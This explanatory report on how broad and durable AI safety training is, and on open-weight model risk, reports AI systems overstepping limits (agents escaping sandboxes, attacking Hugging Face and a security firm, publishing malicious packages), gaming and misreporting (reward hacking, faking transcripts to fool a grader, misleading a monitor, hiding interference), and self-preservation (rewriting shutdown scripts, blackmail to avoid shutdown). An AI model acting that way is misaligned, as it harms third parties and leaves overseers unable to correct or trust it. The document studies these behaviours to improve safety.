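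At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed interest in falsifying their own transcripts, and about 7% managed to fake some entries, though only in small trials. As far as METR could tell, the agents were trying to fool the automated grader, not people. That finding is less certain than the others because the investigators had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts. They delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

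### Why it happened

Many of the tasks were impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

An agent that gave up on an impossible task would have done no harm, but OpenAI had trained the research model to persist. The longer OpenAI let agents work on a problem, the more likely they were to probe their environment and find the message board.

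Training had also rewarded agents for getting around limits. In one training task, an agent had to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no such setting. The agent took control of the machine to change the time, and training rewarded it again. OpenAI searched past training runs and found that this kind of probing had increased as training went on. Serious cases of unauthorized communication between agents had also increased sharply.

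AI researchers call such cheating reward hacking: a model gets the reward without doing the task as intended. It isn't limited to OpenAI's models. OpenAI notes in its research that partly trained versions of several leading models reason explicitly about what a grader will reward, without being prompted to.

Fixing the tasks that give faulty rewards would help, but it would not replace deeper safety training. OpenAI says its training runs are so large that it can't easily make every problem solvable in the intended way. Some faulty rewards will always get through, so developers need models whose good conduct generalizes broadly enough to persist despite them. The research model's good conduct did not generalize that broadly, so the problem was shallow safety training as well as faulty rewards.

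There may also be a connection with shallowness in the original sense. Llama-2 tended to continue a harmful answer once somebody had written the first few words. Similarly, an agent hours into a bad plan has a long record of its own bad steps to continue from. This is only an analogy, since the investigators didn't test whether the two failures have the same cause.

### Similar incidents

OpenAI had already seen milder versions of the problem in ordinary research. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Staff told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its closed environment, then published the results publicly on GitHub because its benchmark's instructions said to. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI paused access, retrained the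 model and added monitoring. It published this account on July 20, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack.

Anthropic's models have attacked real systems too. In four incidents, an outside company built a hacking exercise and told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site that programmers use. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

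Anthropic first described three of these cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that the internet it saw was simulated. It changed its assessment in September 2026, after rerunning Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

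Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission because the company shared the fictional target's name. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model proceeded much less often. More careful instructions might have prevented that incident, whereas Mythos 5 needed better training or a working barrier.

Outside testers have seen the same thing. The UK's AI Security Institute found 19 unauthorized actions by models in one set of hacking tests, according to OpenAI (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and another developer's models took the rest.

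In all these tests except OpenAI's research work, the model was told to hack something, so they are poor evidence about ordinary use. In September, Anthropic thought such behavior unlikely when nobody had asked Claude for a cyberattack. But it has also simulated ordinary work such as software engineering, with tasks that a model couldn't finish without probing or escaping its closed environment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape in 70% of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 56%. Anthropic now runs these simulations as a standard part of its pre-release testing.

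The July agents had to break in before they could do damage, but many deployed models already have access to sensitive systems. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* reports that models now run on classified US military networks and that the Pentagon's AI platform has reached more than 1.3 million users. The paper recommends that the government test and monitor these models much as it vets staff.

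### Safeguards around the model

The incident gives people who would postpone depth research a strong argument, because the agents ran without the safeguards that surround OpenAI's products. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises computer systems during ExploitGym. When it added its products' system prompt (a set of standing instructions) and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools), the rate could fall more than 100-fold.

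This result is preliminary, and OpenAI attributes it to the ChatGPT harness in one part of its report and to the harness of Codex, its coding tool, in another. Still, few training methods have come close to a 100-fold improvement, and this improvement required no research on training.

Monitoring would have helped too. OpenAI offers Codex customers a second model that reviews risky actions before they run, and that model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the transcripts OpenAI tried it on. OpenAI has also expanded its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning, and says the new system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Anthropic says it has built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they run, then ends the task and alerts a person.

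However, relying on these measures alone is risky, because a system prompt works only if the model follows it, and models learn to do that in training. The model that posted to GitHub had clear instructions to use Slack. OpenAI later found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember kept their behavior acceptable for longer.

A misbehaving model can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested whether the system that reviews transcripts after the fact would have caught its three main incidents. It would have missed the one with Mythos 5, flagging only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's claims that everything was simulated also misled the monitor. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The filters that block hacking on Claude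 Fable 5 would have stopped all three incidents, but Anthropic has to turn them off to measure hacking ability.

Even a few agents can be dangerous when a developer runs tens of thousands. If a 100-fold reduction had applied evenly to the July attack, about 7 agents would have joined instead of 700. Seven agents probably couldn't have organized the same operation, but one agent found the login details that opened the way into Hugging Face, and one found the first way to extract data from its servers.

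In the earlier calculation of what depth research is worth, the model's own unwanted actions contributed 0.90. If outer safeguards cut the chance of serious harm 100-fold everywhere, that contribution would fall to 0.009 and deeper training would hardly matter. If half the risk comes from places where the safeguards are off or don't work, it would fall only to about 0.45. These numbers are invented, but the comparison shows that the case for deeper training depends on how much of the risk comes from internal research, tests and other work outside the developer's protected products.

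OpenAI is both tightening its security and expanding its safety training. It is adding more safety material to pretraining, covering destructive actions, unauthorized access and harm to third parties. It is also extending alignment reward models, which score a model's conduct, throughout its reinforcement learning, so that a model that breaks the rules to finish a task should lose reward. And it will test models it doesn't plan to release, since one of those did most of the damage. OpenAI presented these measures as plans and work in progress, so they show what the company thinks is worth doing, but not yet whether it works.

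### How bad habits spread

Broader safety training is worth the effort only if a model's behavior in one setting affects its behavior in others. There is good evidence that bad behavior spreads this way.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws that the model didn't mention to the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, for instance by saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It disappeared in a comparison version where the users asked for insecure code to teach a class on security, so the effect depended on whether writing the flawed code was a way of harming the user.

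In November 2025, Anthropic showed that reward hacking could produce something similar. It taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but also began to cooperate with malicious users, fake good behavior and attempt sabotage. After ordinary chat-based safety training, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but kept misbehaving when it worked as an agent.

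That safety training was shallow in the sense that matters here, because it hadn't extended to the setting in which the model was dangerous. Nobody had attacked the model or removed anything from it. Anyone who tested it only in conversation would have thought the problem solved. Anthropic found three remedies: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there. The last works because a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to see itself as breaking the rules.

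Anthropic later built a simplified simulation of the July attack, with an impossible task, a message board and a fake Hugging Face. Eight of its models never attacked. Anthropic had also deliberately trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat, and that variant attacked in 38% of runs. The simulation used simple exploits, so it measured willingness to attack more than skill.

Rewarded cheating doesn't explain everything, though. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the source of its biased reasoning and found mild examples, but these didn't become more common as training went on, and Anthropic couldn't identify a single cause.

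### How far good habits spread

Good behavior can spread too, but less reliably, and much depends on the training examples. The most detailed evidence comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026). *Teaching Claude Why* examined why Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of those models' safety training had consisted of chats without tools. The researchers concluded that this training had a gap, and that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it from science fiction.

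They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three dilemmas involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing somebody for a crime.

| What the training examples showed | Size in tokens | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| The model resisting temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
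| The same, with the model discussing its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| More examples of that kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| The model advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The most discouraging result is in the second row, where training on about 10,000 examples of the model doing the right thing in situations much like the test hardly helped. Examples in which the model also explained its reasons worked far better.

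The last row is the best evidence for breadth. In its training examples, the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks, whereas in the tests the model itself has to act. Yet training on these examples worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the tests, and the resulting model did better on a wider set of alignment tests. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate of misbehavior went back up to 19%.

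Training a model directly on a test can also hide a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anybody in the tests, but in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have rated the two models equally safe.

Training on material that resembles pretraining data can also help. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which matters because models pick up the habit of cheating during that stage.

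Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in pretraining, using models with 6.9 billion weights. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, while documents about misbehaving AIs made the models worse. Later training weakened both effects but didn't erase them. In earlier, preliminary work, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents discussing Claude's tendency to cheat, without showing how, can raise or lower the amount of cheating. These results support OpenAI's decision to put safety material into pretraining, although the models Tice, Radmard and colleagues used are far smaller than OpenAI's.

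The one direct comparison on a leading model comes from Anthropic's training of Mythos 5. A few early training tasks contained a legitimate obstacle and rewarded the model only for accepting that it couldn't finish. Anthropic trained one version with these tasks and one without. Staff found the version without them much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy, so Anthropic released that version.

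Anthropic now considers that a mistake. It later resumed the training from a midway point with a wider set of such tasks. On a separate test that the training tasks hadn't copied, the resulting model's average score for biased reasoning was 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10.

Newer models also do better, though they differ in many ways besides safety training. In simulated hacking exercises whose only solution was out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In the simulations of ordinary coding work, their rates of attempted escape were 59%, 15% and zero, respectively.

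All these results come from simulations, and models may behave differently when they suspect a test. In Anthropic's exercises, the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the situation was fake. Anthropic admits that its tests before release hadn't revealed how badly Mythos 5 could behave, and it says that robustly aligning extremely powerful models is an unsolved technical problem.

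The methods that work best so far were discovered recently, and methods that look just as sensible, such as showing the model ten thousand good decisions, barely work. That suggests research on breadth can still produce large gains. It also means a developer can't assume its training is broad without testing the model in settings very different from those used in training.

### Are refusals and conduct the same problem?

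Someone who wants to postpone research on deep safety training could accept all this and still object that it concerns a different subject. Most research on shallow safety training is about whether a model refuses a user's harmful request, whereas the July agents were doing a legitimate task by illegitimate means.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, distinguish harmful compliance, where a model does the harmful thing a user asks for, from agentic misalignment, where it acts on its own motives against the user's instructions. The two need different safeguards. A company can ban a user who asks for nerve gas, but banning users does not stop a model from cheating on its assigned tasks. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, refusal training for chats did not remove misbehavior by agents.

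But the two kinds of behavior influence each other during training. The model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became more willing to help malicious users. In the other direction, Kutasov and colleagues took existing tasks that teach the model to respond safely to harmful requests and added descriptions of irrelevant tools, leaving the requests unchanged. After training on these tasks, the model misbehaved substantially less in the dilemmas where it acted alone.

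One of Lynch and colleagues' simulations shows that the same model in the same situation can comply too much, behave well, or act without permission. A fictional founder who is closing a company asks GPT-5.5 to help send investors a misleading notice that hides a $35,000 payment to the founder. In one run, the model sends the notice and removes the payment from the records. In another, it refuses. In a third, it sends the notice, later finds stronger evidence of fraud, and secretly passes information to the company's lawyer. It then warns the investors, although the founder has told it to stop.

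Stronger moral objections also don't automatically make a model safer. In another simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with a planned experiment at an AI company. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Ten of the other models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, though most of them sometimes interfered openly. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that made models fail, so these rates are weak evidence of how often it would happen in practice. Still, a model that extends its refusals to new situations without also learning to respect its limits could become more troublesome as an agent.

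Refusals and conduct are different behaviors that partly depend on the same training. Research that only makes refusals last for more tokens, or survive a particular jailbreak, shouldn't get much credit for preventing a repeat of what happened in July. Research on why a model generalizes well or badly should get more, because its results have improved conduct in situations the training never covered.

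### Would resistance to removal help?

Making safety training hard to remove would have done little about the incidents in this section, because nobody tried to remove it and the agents ran on the weights OpenAI had given them. Existing defenses against deliberate removal mostly protect refusals or suppress dangerous knowledge, and neither would make an agent give up on an impossible task. A developer also cannot leave hacking skills out of a model meant to write and test software.

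The two goals could overlap because a developer's own reinforcement learning can erode good behavior much as an attacker's fine-tuning does, by rewarding something that conflicts with it. A method that kept a model honest through thousands of updates that reward cheating would be useful even if no outsider touched the weights. But current defenses such as TAR and PATCHER train models against simulated attacks that use harmful examples. Rewards for finishing ordinary tasks shaped OpenAI's research model, and a defense that blocked learning from those rewards would also block the training the developer wants.

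Hardening a model could also preserve its existing faults. OpenAI discovered several of its research model's bad behaviors only after the attack, when it searched old training runs.

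## Do open-weight models near the frontier defeat the argument?

The case for postponing research on deep safety training holds only while the most dangerous models stay closed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can keep their weights secret, but they can't stop other companies from publishing theirs. If a published model can do nearly everything a secret one can, someone who wants help with a crime can download it, remove its safety training and use it instead of a closed model.

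### How far behind are open models?

Many companies now publish model weights. In China, DeepSeek publishes its V4 models, Alibaba publishes Qwen, Moonshot AI publishes Kimi and Z.ai publishes GLM. Elsewhere, OpenAI has published gpt-oss, Mistral has published Large 4 and Amazon has published Ergo.

Researchers usually express the distance between open and closed models in months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) describes one way to calculate this lag, as $D - T$, where $D$ is the date an open model was released and $T$ is the date a closed model first scored at least as well. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of difficult tests, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60, so an open model can be much less capable than the best closed model even when the lag is short.

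The research group Epoch AI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the UK's AISI each estimated in 2026 how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports AISI's estimate. The figures for single skills come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
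|---|---|---|
| CAISI, tested in April | DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine tests in five areas | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | General ability of the best open models since January | 4 months |
| AISI, August | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking, with GLM-5.3 the best open model | 6–7 months |

The two general estimates differ partly because CAISI tested one model, while Epoch AI averaged over the best open models. Digital Today reported that V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, released in August 2025.

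Open-weight models aren't clearly catching up with the frontier. Epoch AI earlier estimated an average lag of three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025.

The lag in hacking ability matters more here than the lag in average ability. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so if the hacking lag stays at six to seven months, an open model will match Fable 5's hacking ability around the turn of the year. Anthropic's filters and bans would then no longer keep that level of ability from anyone who can run the open model.

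Running the largest models takes money, though. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Tunguz (2026). At two bytes each, they would fill 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting those chips at $3 an hour each would cost about $5,000 a day. Compressing each weight to half a byte would reduce this to 18 chips and about $1,300 a day, perhaps with some loss of quality. An amateur couldn't pay that for long, but a criminal group could, and a business that rented out an altered model could split the cost among many customers.

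Good figures on how many people use open models are scarce. In a talk from late 2025, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper described exponential growth in their use on Hugging Face. Also in 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's products were contributing to a rapid rise in the global use of Chinese models. gpt-oss-120b gets three million downloads a month, which also suggests wide use, although one user can download a model many times.

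### What happens to the safety training

Casper also searched Hugging Face for the words "uncensored" and "abliterated" and found some 7,000 models that people had altered to remove their safeguards. The count is rough because it may include several copies of the same model in different formats, and it misses altered models that are private or have other names. Many of the models are probably too small to be dangerous. Since use was growing quickly, the number is probably higher now.

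Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of abliterated versions of gpt-oss appeared after its release. Their exact number matters less than their existence, because once one person has shared such a copy, anyone who wants a model that doesn't refuse can download it without knowing how to fine-tune.

The clearest harm from open models so far comes from image generators. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, which works against child sexual abuse material online. The foundation has observed that offenders choose open models to make such images because they can run them on their own devices, with little chance of moderation or detection. This shows that criminals will take advantage of running a model where nobody is watching, but not that open language models have caused harm on the same scale.

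### DeepSeek's model without its guardrails

Even a user who runs downloaded weights unchanged loses the protections on the developer's servers. The *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), by the Chinese safety organization Concordia AI, measured how much difference those protections make. DeepSeek commissioned the study, but Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests itself, for a fee agreed in advance.

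In tests, guardrails reduced the model's resistance to being shut down but did not eliminate it. The model rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

Concordia AI accessed the model through an online service and didn't alter its weights, so the 40% figure describes a model with its safety training intact. It is evidence that this training lacked breadth. An attacker who retrained the model could presumably make it behave worse.

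The model often noticed that it was being tested, so Concordia AI advises caution in interpreting the shutdown results. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might treat the shutdown as a game and behave worse. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a separate Chinese test in October also found that DeepSeek's latest model could disable software meant to shut it down.

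Concordia AI also attacked the model with jailbreaks that adapted to its defenses. These jailbreaks lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the field. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. This supports the premise that outer safeguards can provide much of a closed model's protection, and shows how much protection disappears when someone downloads the weights.

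In all five fields that Concordia AI tested, V4 Pro 0813 had weaker dangerous abilities than the best closed and open models. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests and might help with laboratory troubleshooting.

A company that runs this model on its own computers has to add guardrails itself, and may not realize that it needs them. Broader safety training would help such users because it comes with the download. It would do much less against people who remove it on purpose.

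### Assuming the worst before release

When OpenAI was deciding whether to publish gpt-oss, it assumed that someone would deliberately remove the model's safety training. In July 2025 it delayed the release for more safety testing. It then fine-tuned the model, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and compared the result with existing models.

The altered gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger threshold in both fields. The altered model may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models. Özcan and colleagues report that OpenAI concluded gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, open or closed. OpenAI published the weights in August.

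This method doesn't rely on safety training. A developer that assumes attackers will remove every refusal, and still finds the model safe enough to publish, can release it without waiting for research on how to resist such attacks. Open release therefore doesn't always require deep safety training. But once a model would be too dangerous without its refusals, the developer has to withhold it, remove its dangerous abilities, or make them hard to restore.

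An open model that only equaled a closed one would still give attackers something new, because a downloaded model doesn't come with the provider's protections. People who used o3 had to get past OpenAI's filters and risked a ban. The comparison with o3 is reassuring mainly because OpenAI had judged o3 itself to be below the threshold.

Özcan and colleagues object that the standard shifts with each release. If every developer may publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last, the increases compound. Ten releases that each add 5% to the best available ability would raise it by 63%, though no single change looked large. They also criticize the lack of outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

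### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its rules. The company said it remains committed to open weights, but for the first time it described when it would withhold them. It would give each model a separate rating, on a three-tier scale, for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that a model could therefore be in the lowest tier for biology and the highest for cyberattacks.

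| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above that model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | A documented safety margin between the remaining risk and DeepSeek's "red lines" |

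Before publishing any model, DeepSeek would test it without the guardrails that run on its servers. Hosted service and open release would need separate approvals, so DeepSeek could offer a model online and still withhold its weights.

*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), a detailed Chinese account of DeepSeek's policy, reports that the company would prefer safeguards for L2 models that keep working after release. This gives an open-weight developer a practical reason to want safeguards that are hard to remove. If hardening a model or filtering its training data lowered the remaining risk enough, DeepSeek could publish a model it would otherwise have to keep closed.

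The rules are less strict than they may seem. Based on Concordia AI's findings, V4 Pro 0813 would apparently fall into L1 in every area, since its dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open models. DeepSeek could then publish it after an ordinary assessment, even though the model often rewrote its shutdown script. The tiers also depend on how a model compares with others. Suppose the best closed model scores 80 on a hacking test and DeepSeek's new model also scores 80, which puts it in L3. If the best closed model scores 90 six months later, DeepSeek's model drops to L2 without becoming any safer. The further risk analysis is then the only fixed standard left, though it might still stop the release.

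Testing without guardrails is also milder than what OpenAI did to gpt-oss, because it only shows how the published model behaves before anyone alters it. Published accounts of the policy don't mention fine-tuning a model for harm, and Casper argues that a realistic assessment of an open model must include tampering with its weights.

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) points out two other limits. DeepSeek would rely on expert judgment instead of fixed numbers, and it doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of a top-tier model's safety margin. Outsiders would have to trust the company's conclusion.

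The policy may not even be in force. The document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by December 4, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), which worked from copies that other people had saved. The article gives no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have wanted to correct the document or may have changed its mind.

Guancha also reports that Alibaba and Tencent plan to reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models to make open release safer. If the companies remove these abilities instead of training the models to refuse, an attacker will have more work to do. But they may find it hard to weaken the models' hacking abilities without also making them worse at ordinary programming.

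### What this means for a closed developer

Open-weight releases defeat the broadest form of the argument, that secret weights make removal-resistant safety training unimportant everywhere. Closed deployment protects only the models deployed that way, and a criminal needs just one sufficiently capable open model.

The availability of open-weight models near the frontier doesn't mean that Anthropic or OpenAI should make its own closed models harder to retrain. Someone who downloads GLM-5.3 gets the same help from it however hard Claude is to retrain. Open models can even make hardening a closed model less valuable, since the theft of its weights matters less once anyone can download an equally capable model.

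Open releases give a closed company a reason to research deep safety training only if open-weight developers would use what the company learned. This is plausible for methods such as filtering, which any developer that trains its own models could copy. It is less plausible for defenses like TAR, which noticeably lower a model's general ability, because a developer competing for users has little reason to accept that loss.

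Partial adoption of a hardening method would delay attackers only until an equally capable open model appeared without it. If DeepSeek hardened the best open model and an unhardened equivalent appeared two months later, the hardening would have delayed attackers by at most two months. Even if only one open-weight developer near the frontier refused to adopt the method, attackers would use that developer's model.

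The value of the research also depends on adoption. The earlier estimate that deep safety training would avert 2% of the harm from open releases could reflect a one-in-five chance that developers adopt a method and a 10% reduction in harm if they do. If the chance of adoption rose to four in five, the value would rise from 0.40 to 1.60, which would be enough by itself to justify the program.

A closed company that kept its methods secret would get nothing from this route, and the total value of its program would fall from 1.78 to 1.38. It would stay above the threshold of 1 only because of the large contribution from the model's own unwanted actions. The inputs are invented, as before, but the example shows why open-weight models are a better reason to publish depth research than to harden any particular closed model.

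### Can developers keep dangerous models back?

Greenblatt's answer to open weights was to withhold the most dangerous models, and DeepSeek's rule for its top tier is similar. Withholding a model needs no new technique and works against every kind of tampering. A developer can also publish a withheld model later, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

The main difficulty is that every capable developer has to withhold dangerous models. If six developers could each publish one, and each independently had a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all six would hold back is only 53%. In practice, one release would make the others more likely, because other developers could then argue that publishing their own models adds little risk beyond what is already available.

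Developers also have to recognize the danger in time, and Özcan and colleagues warn that it may become clear only after a major misuse. They want shared standards, with stricter conditions for more capable models, so that the decision doesn't rest on each company's judgment.

Withholding weights has drawbacks too. Open weights let outsiders study a model closely and let organizations keep confidential data on their own machines. They also spread power more widely, a benefit that Casper considers hard to overstate. When closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the July break-in, the company used an open one instead.

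Developers have options between releasing all of a model's weights and releasing none. Casper describes split deployment, in which the developer publishes some layers of a model and runs the rest on its own servers. This keeps some control with the developer, but researchers still have to make such systems secure and efficient. Özcan and colleagues suggest that, in the future, developers might give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. That approach risks leaks, as happened with Meta's first Llama model after Meta gave copies of the weights to selected outsiders.

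A withheld model has the same problems as any other closed model. DeepSeek says it protects its systems against theft of model weights, but a company that has usually published its weights may have less practice at keeping them secret.

### What can society do with a few months?

Another reply is that open models will catch up, but the lag gives people time to prepare. If an open model acquires a dangerous ability four to eight months after a closed one, governments and companies have that long to reduce the harm it could do.

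This is most convincing for hacking. Developers of closed models already give their best security models to vetted defenders, who can look for flaws before attackers have an equally capable open model. Operators of power grids and other critical systems can use that time to install fixes, though those who are slow to install them gain nothing from it.

Fewer defenses can be put in place that quickly in biology. Özcan and colleagues recommend more rigorous screening of synthetic DNA orders, so that someone with dangerous instructions would have trouble getting the materials. A DNA seller might improve its screening in a few months, but a law covering every seller would probably take longer. Governments could avoid this problem by acting before any model has dangerous abilities, since they already know roughly which ones to worry about.

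The lag isn't guaranteed to last, either. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards. If open-weight developers don't slow down too, a two-month delay could halve a four-month lag. Distillation could shorten the lag further.

Safeguards that are hard to remove could in principle give society more time. If an open model arrived four months after its closed equivalent and its safeguards held for another two, society would have six months instead of four. But current defenses against fine-tuning last much less than two months. Filtering dangerous biology out of the pretraining data might add more time.

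## Who would benefit from research on deeper safety training, and who would pay?

If longer-lasting safeguards gave society a few more months to prepare for dangerous open models, nearly everyone would benefit, including people who never use AI. The companies with the most money and computing power for this research keep their best models closed, so they would receive only a small part of that benefit. Useful research can therefore go unfunded even if each company acts sensibly in its own interest.

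### Why a training method is a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else and its supplier can't easily stop people from using it. A published training method meets both conditions. Once researchers publish a way to filter virology out of training data, Alibaba, Amazon and a small university can all use it, and the researchers can't charge any of them. An unpublished method meets only the first condition, because its owner can keep it secret.

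*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) makes a similar argument about data that makes models safer. Any number of people can benefit from a safer model, so each developer is tempted to let others collect the data. A developer that collects it anyway may fall behind rivals that don't, though this depends on how much customers care about safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that safety research must be paid for in advance and costs the same whether one company uses the result or fifty do. It suggests that the world gets too little exploratory safety research as a result.

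Suppose a research program costs $20 million and would avert $200 million of expected harm. A closed developer might bear 4% of that harm itself, through lawsuits, lost sales and stricter rules after a disaster. If $b_i$ is the benefit to developer $i$ and $C$ is the cost, the developer will pay for the program alone only if $b_i > C$, but society gains whenever

$$\sum_j b_j > C$$

where the sum covers everyone affected. The developer would spend $20 million to gain $8 million, so it ranks the program low. Society would gain $200 million for the same $20 million, so it ranks the program high. Both are right, given these invented numbers.

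Five such developers could split the cost, paying $4 million each, and each would end up $4 million better off. But each would gain more if the other four paid, which is why such deals are hard to arrange.

This argument applies mainly to resistance to removal. A closed developer keeps much of the benefit of breadth, because its own agents cause fewer incidents and its customers get a more reliable product. OpenAI and Anthropic already fund that research. Resistance mostly protects people from models that other companies publish, and a closed developer that worked on it would also help its competitors release their models more safely.

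### Who does the work

Universities, nonprofits and government institutes do much of the published research on open-weight safeguards. The filtering study by O'Brien and colleagues came from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The research agenda by Casper and colleagues has 22 authors, none of whom lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or any of the main Chinese developers as an employer.

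Closed developers have contributed too. Anthropic published a study of filtering in August 2025, with results similar to O'Brien and colleagues', and OpenAI published its method of fine-tuning gpt-oss for harm before release. Both companies had their own reasons to do the work, and publishing it added little to the cost.

The cost of one experiment helps explain this division of labor. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on at least 500 billion tokens. Each model took about 2 × 10^22 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. A chip performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second would need about 14,000 hours, or roughly $43,000 at $3 an hour. A model with ten times the weights, trained on ten times the text, would cost about $4.3 million, and a proper comparison requires several models.

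A university would struggle to pay for this research, but the sum is small for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on one model. O'Brien (2026) describes the filtering study as one of only a handful from outside the frontier companies to train language models from scratch, and wants to know how filtering works at larger scales. The frontier companies could most easily find out, but they have less reason to do so.

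Individual researchers also have weak incentives. Casper and colleagues note that any safeguard for an open model will resist only so much tampering, so a researcher may put a lot of effort into one for little reward.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for data filtering and better ways of removing dangerous abilities, but an international list of priorities doesn't pay for the work. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that governments match what developers contribute, using a method called quadratic funding. If developer $i$ gives $c_i$ to a project, the project receives

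$$\Big( \sum_i \sqrt{c_i} \Big)^2$$

If four developers each give $1 million to a project, the government adds $12 million, but it adds nothing if one developer gives the whole $4 million. The formula favors projects that many developers find useful, as a public good should be, but the government would have to stop companies from colluding to get larger matches. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* discusses another option, which is to make developers insure one another through a jointly owned insurer. The insurer could then fund safety research for all of them.

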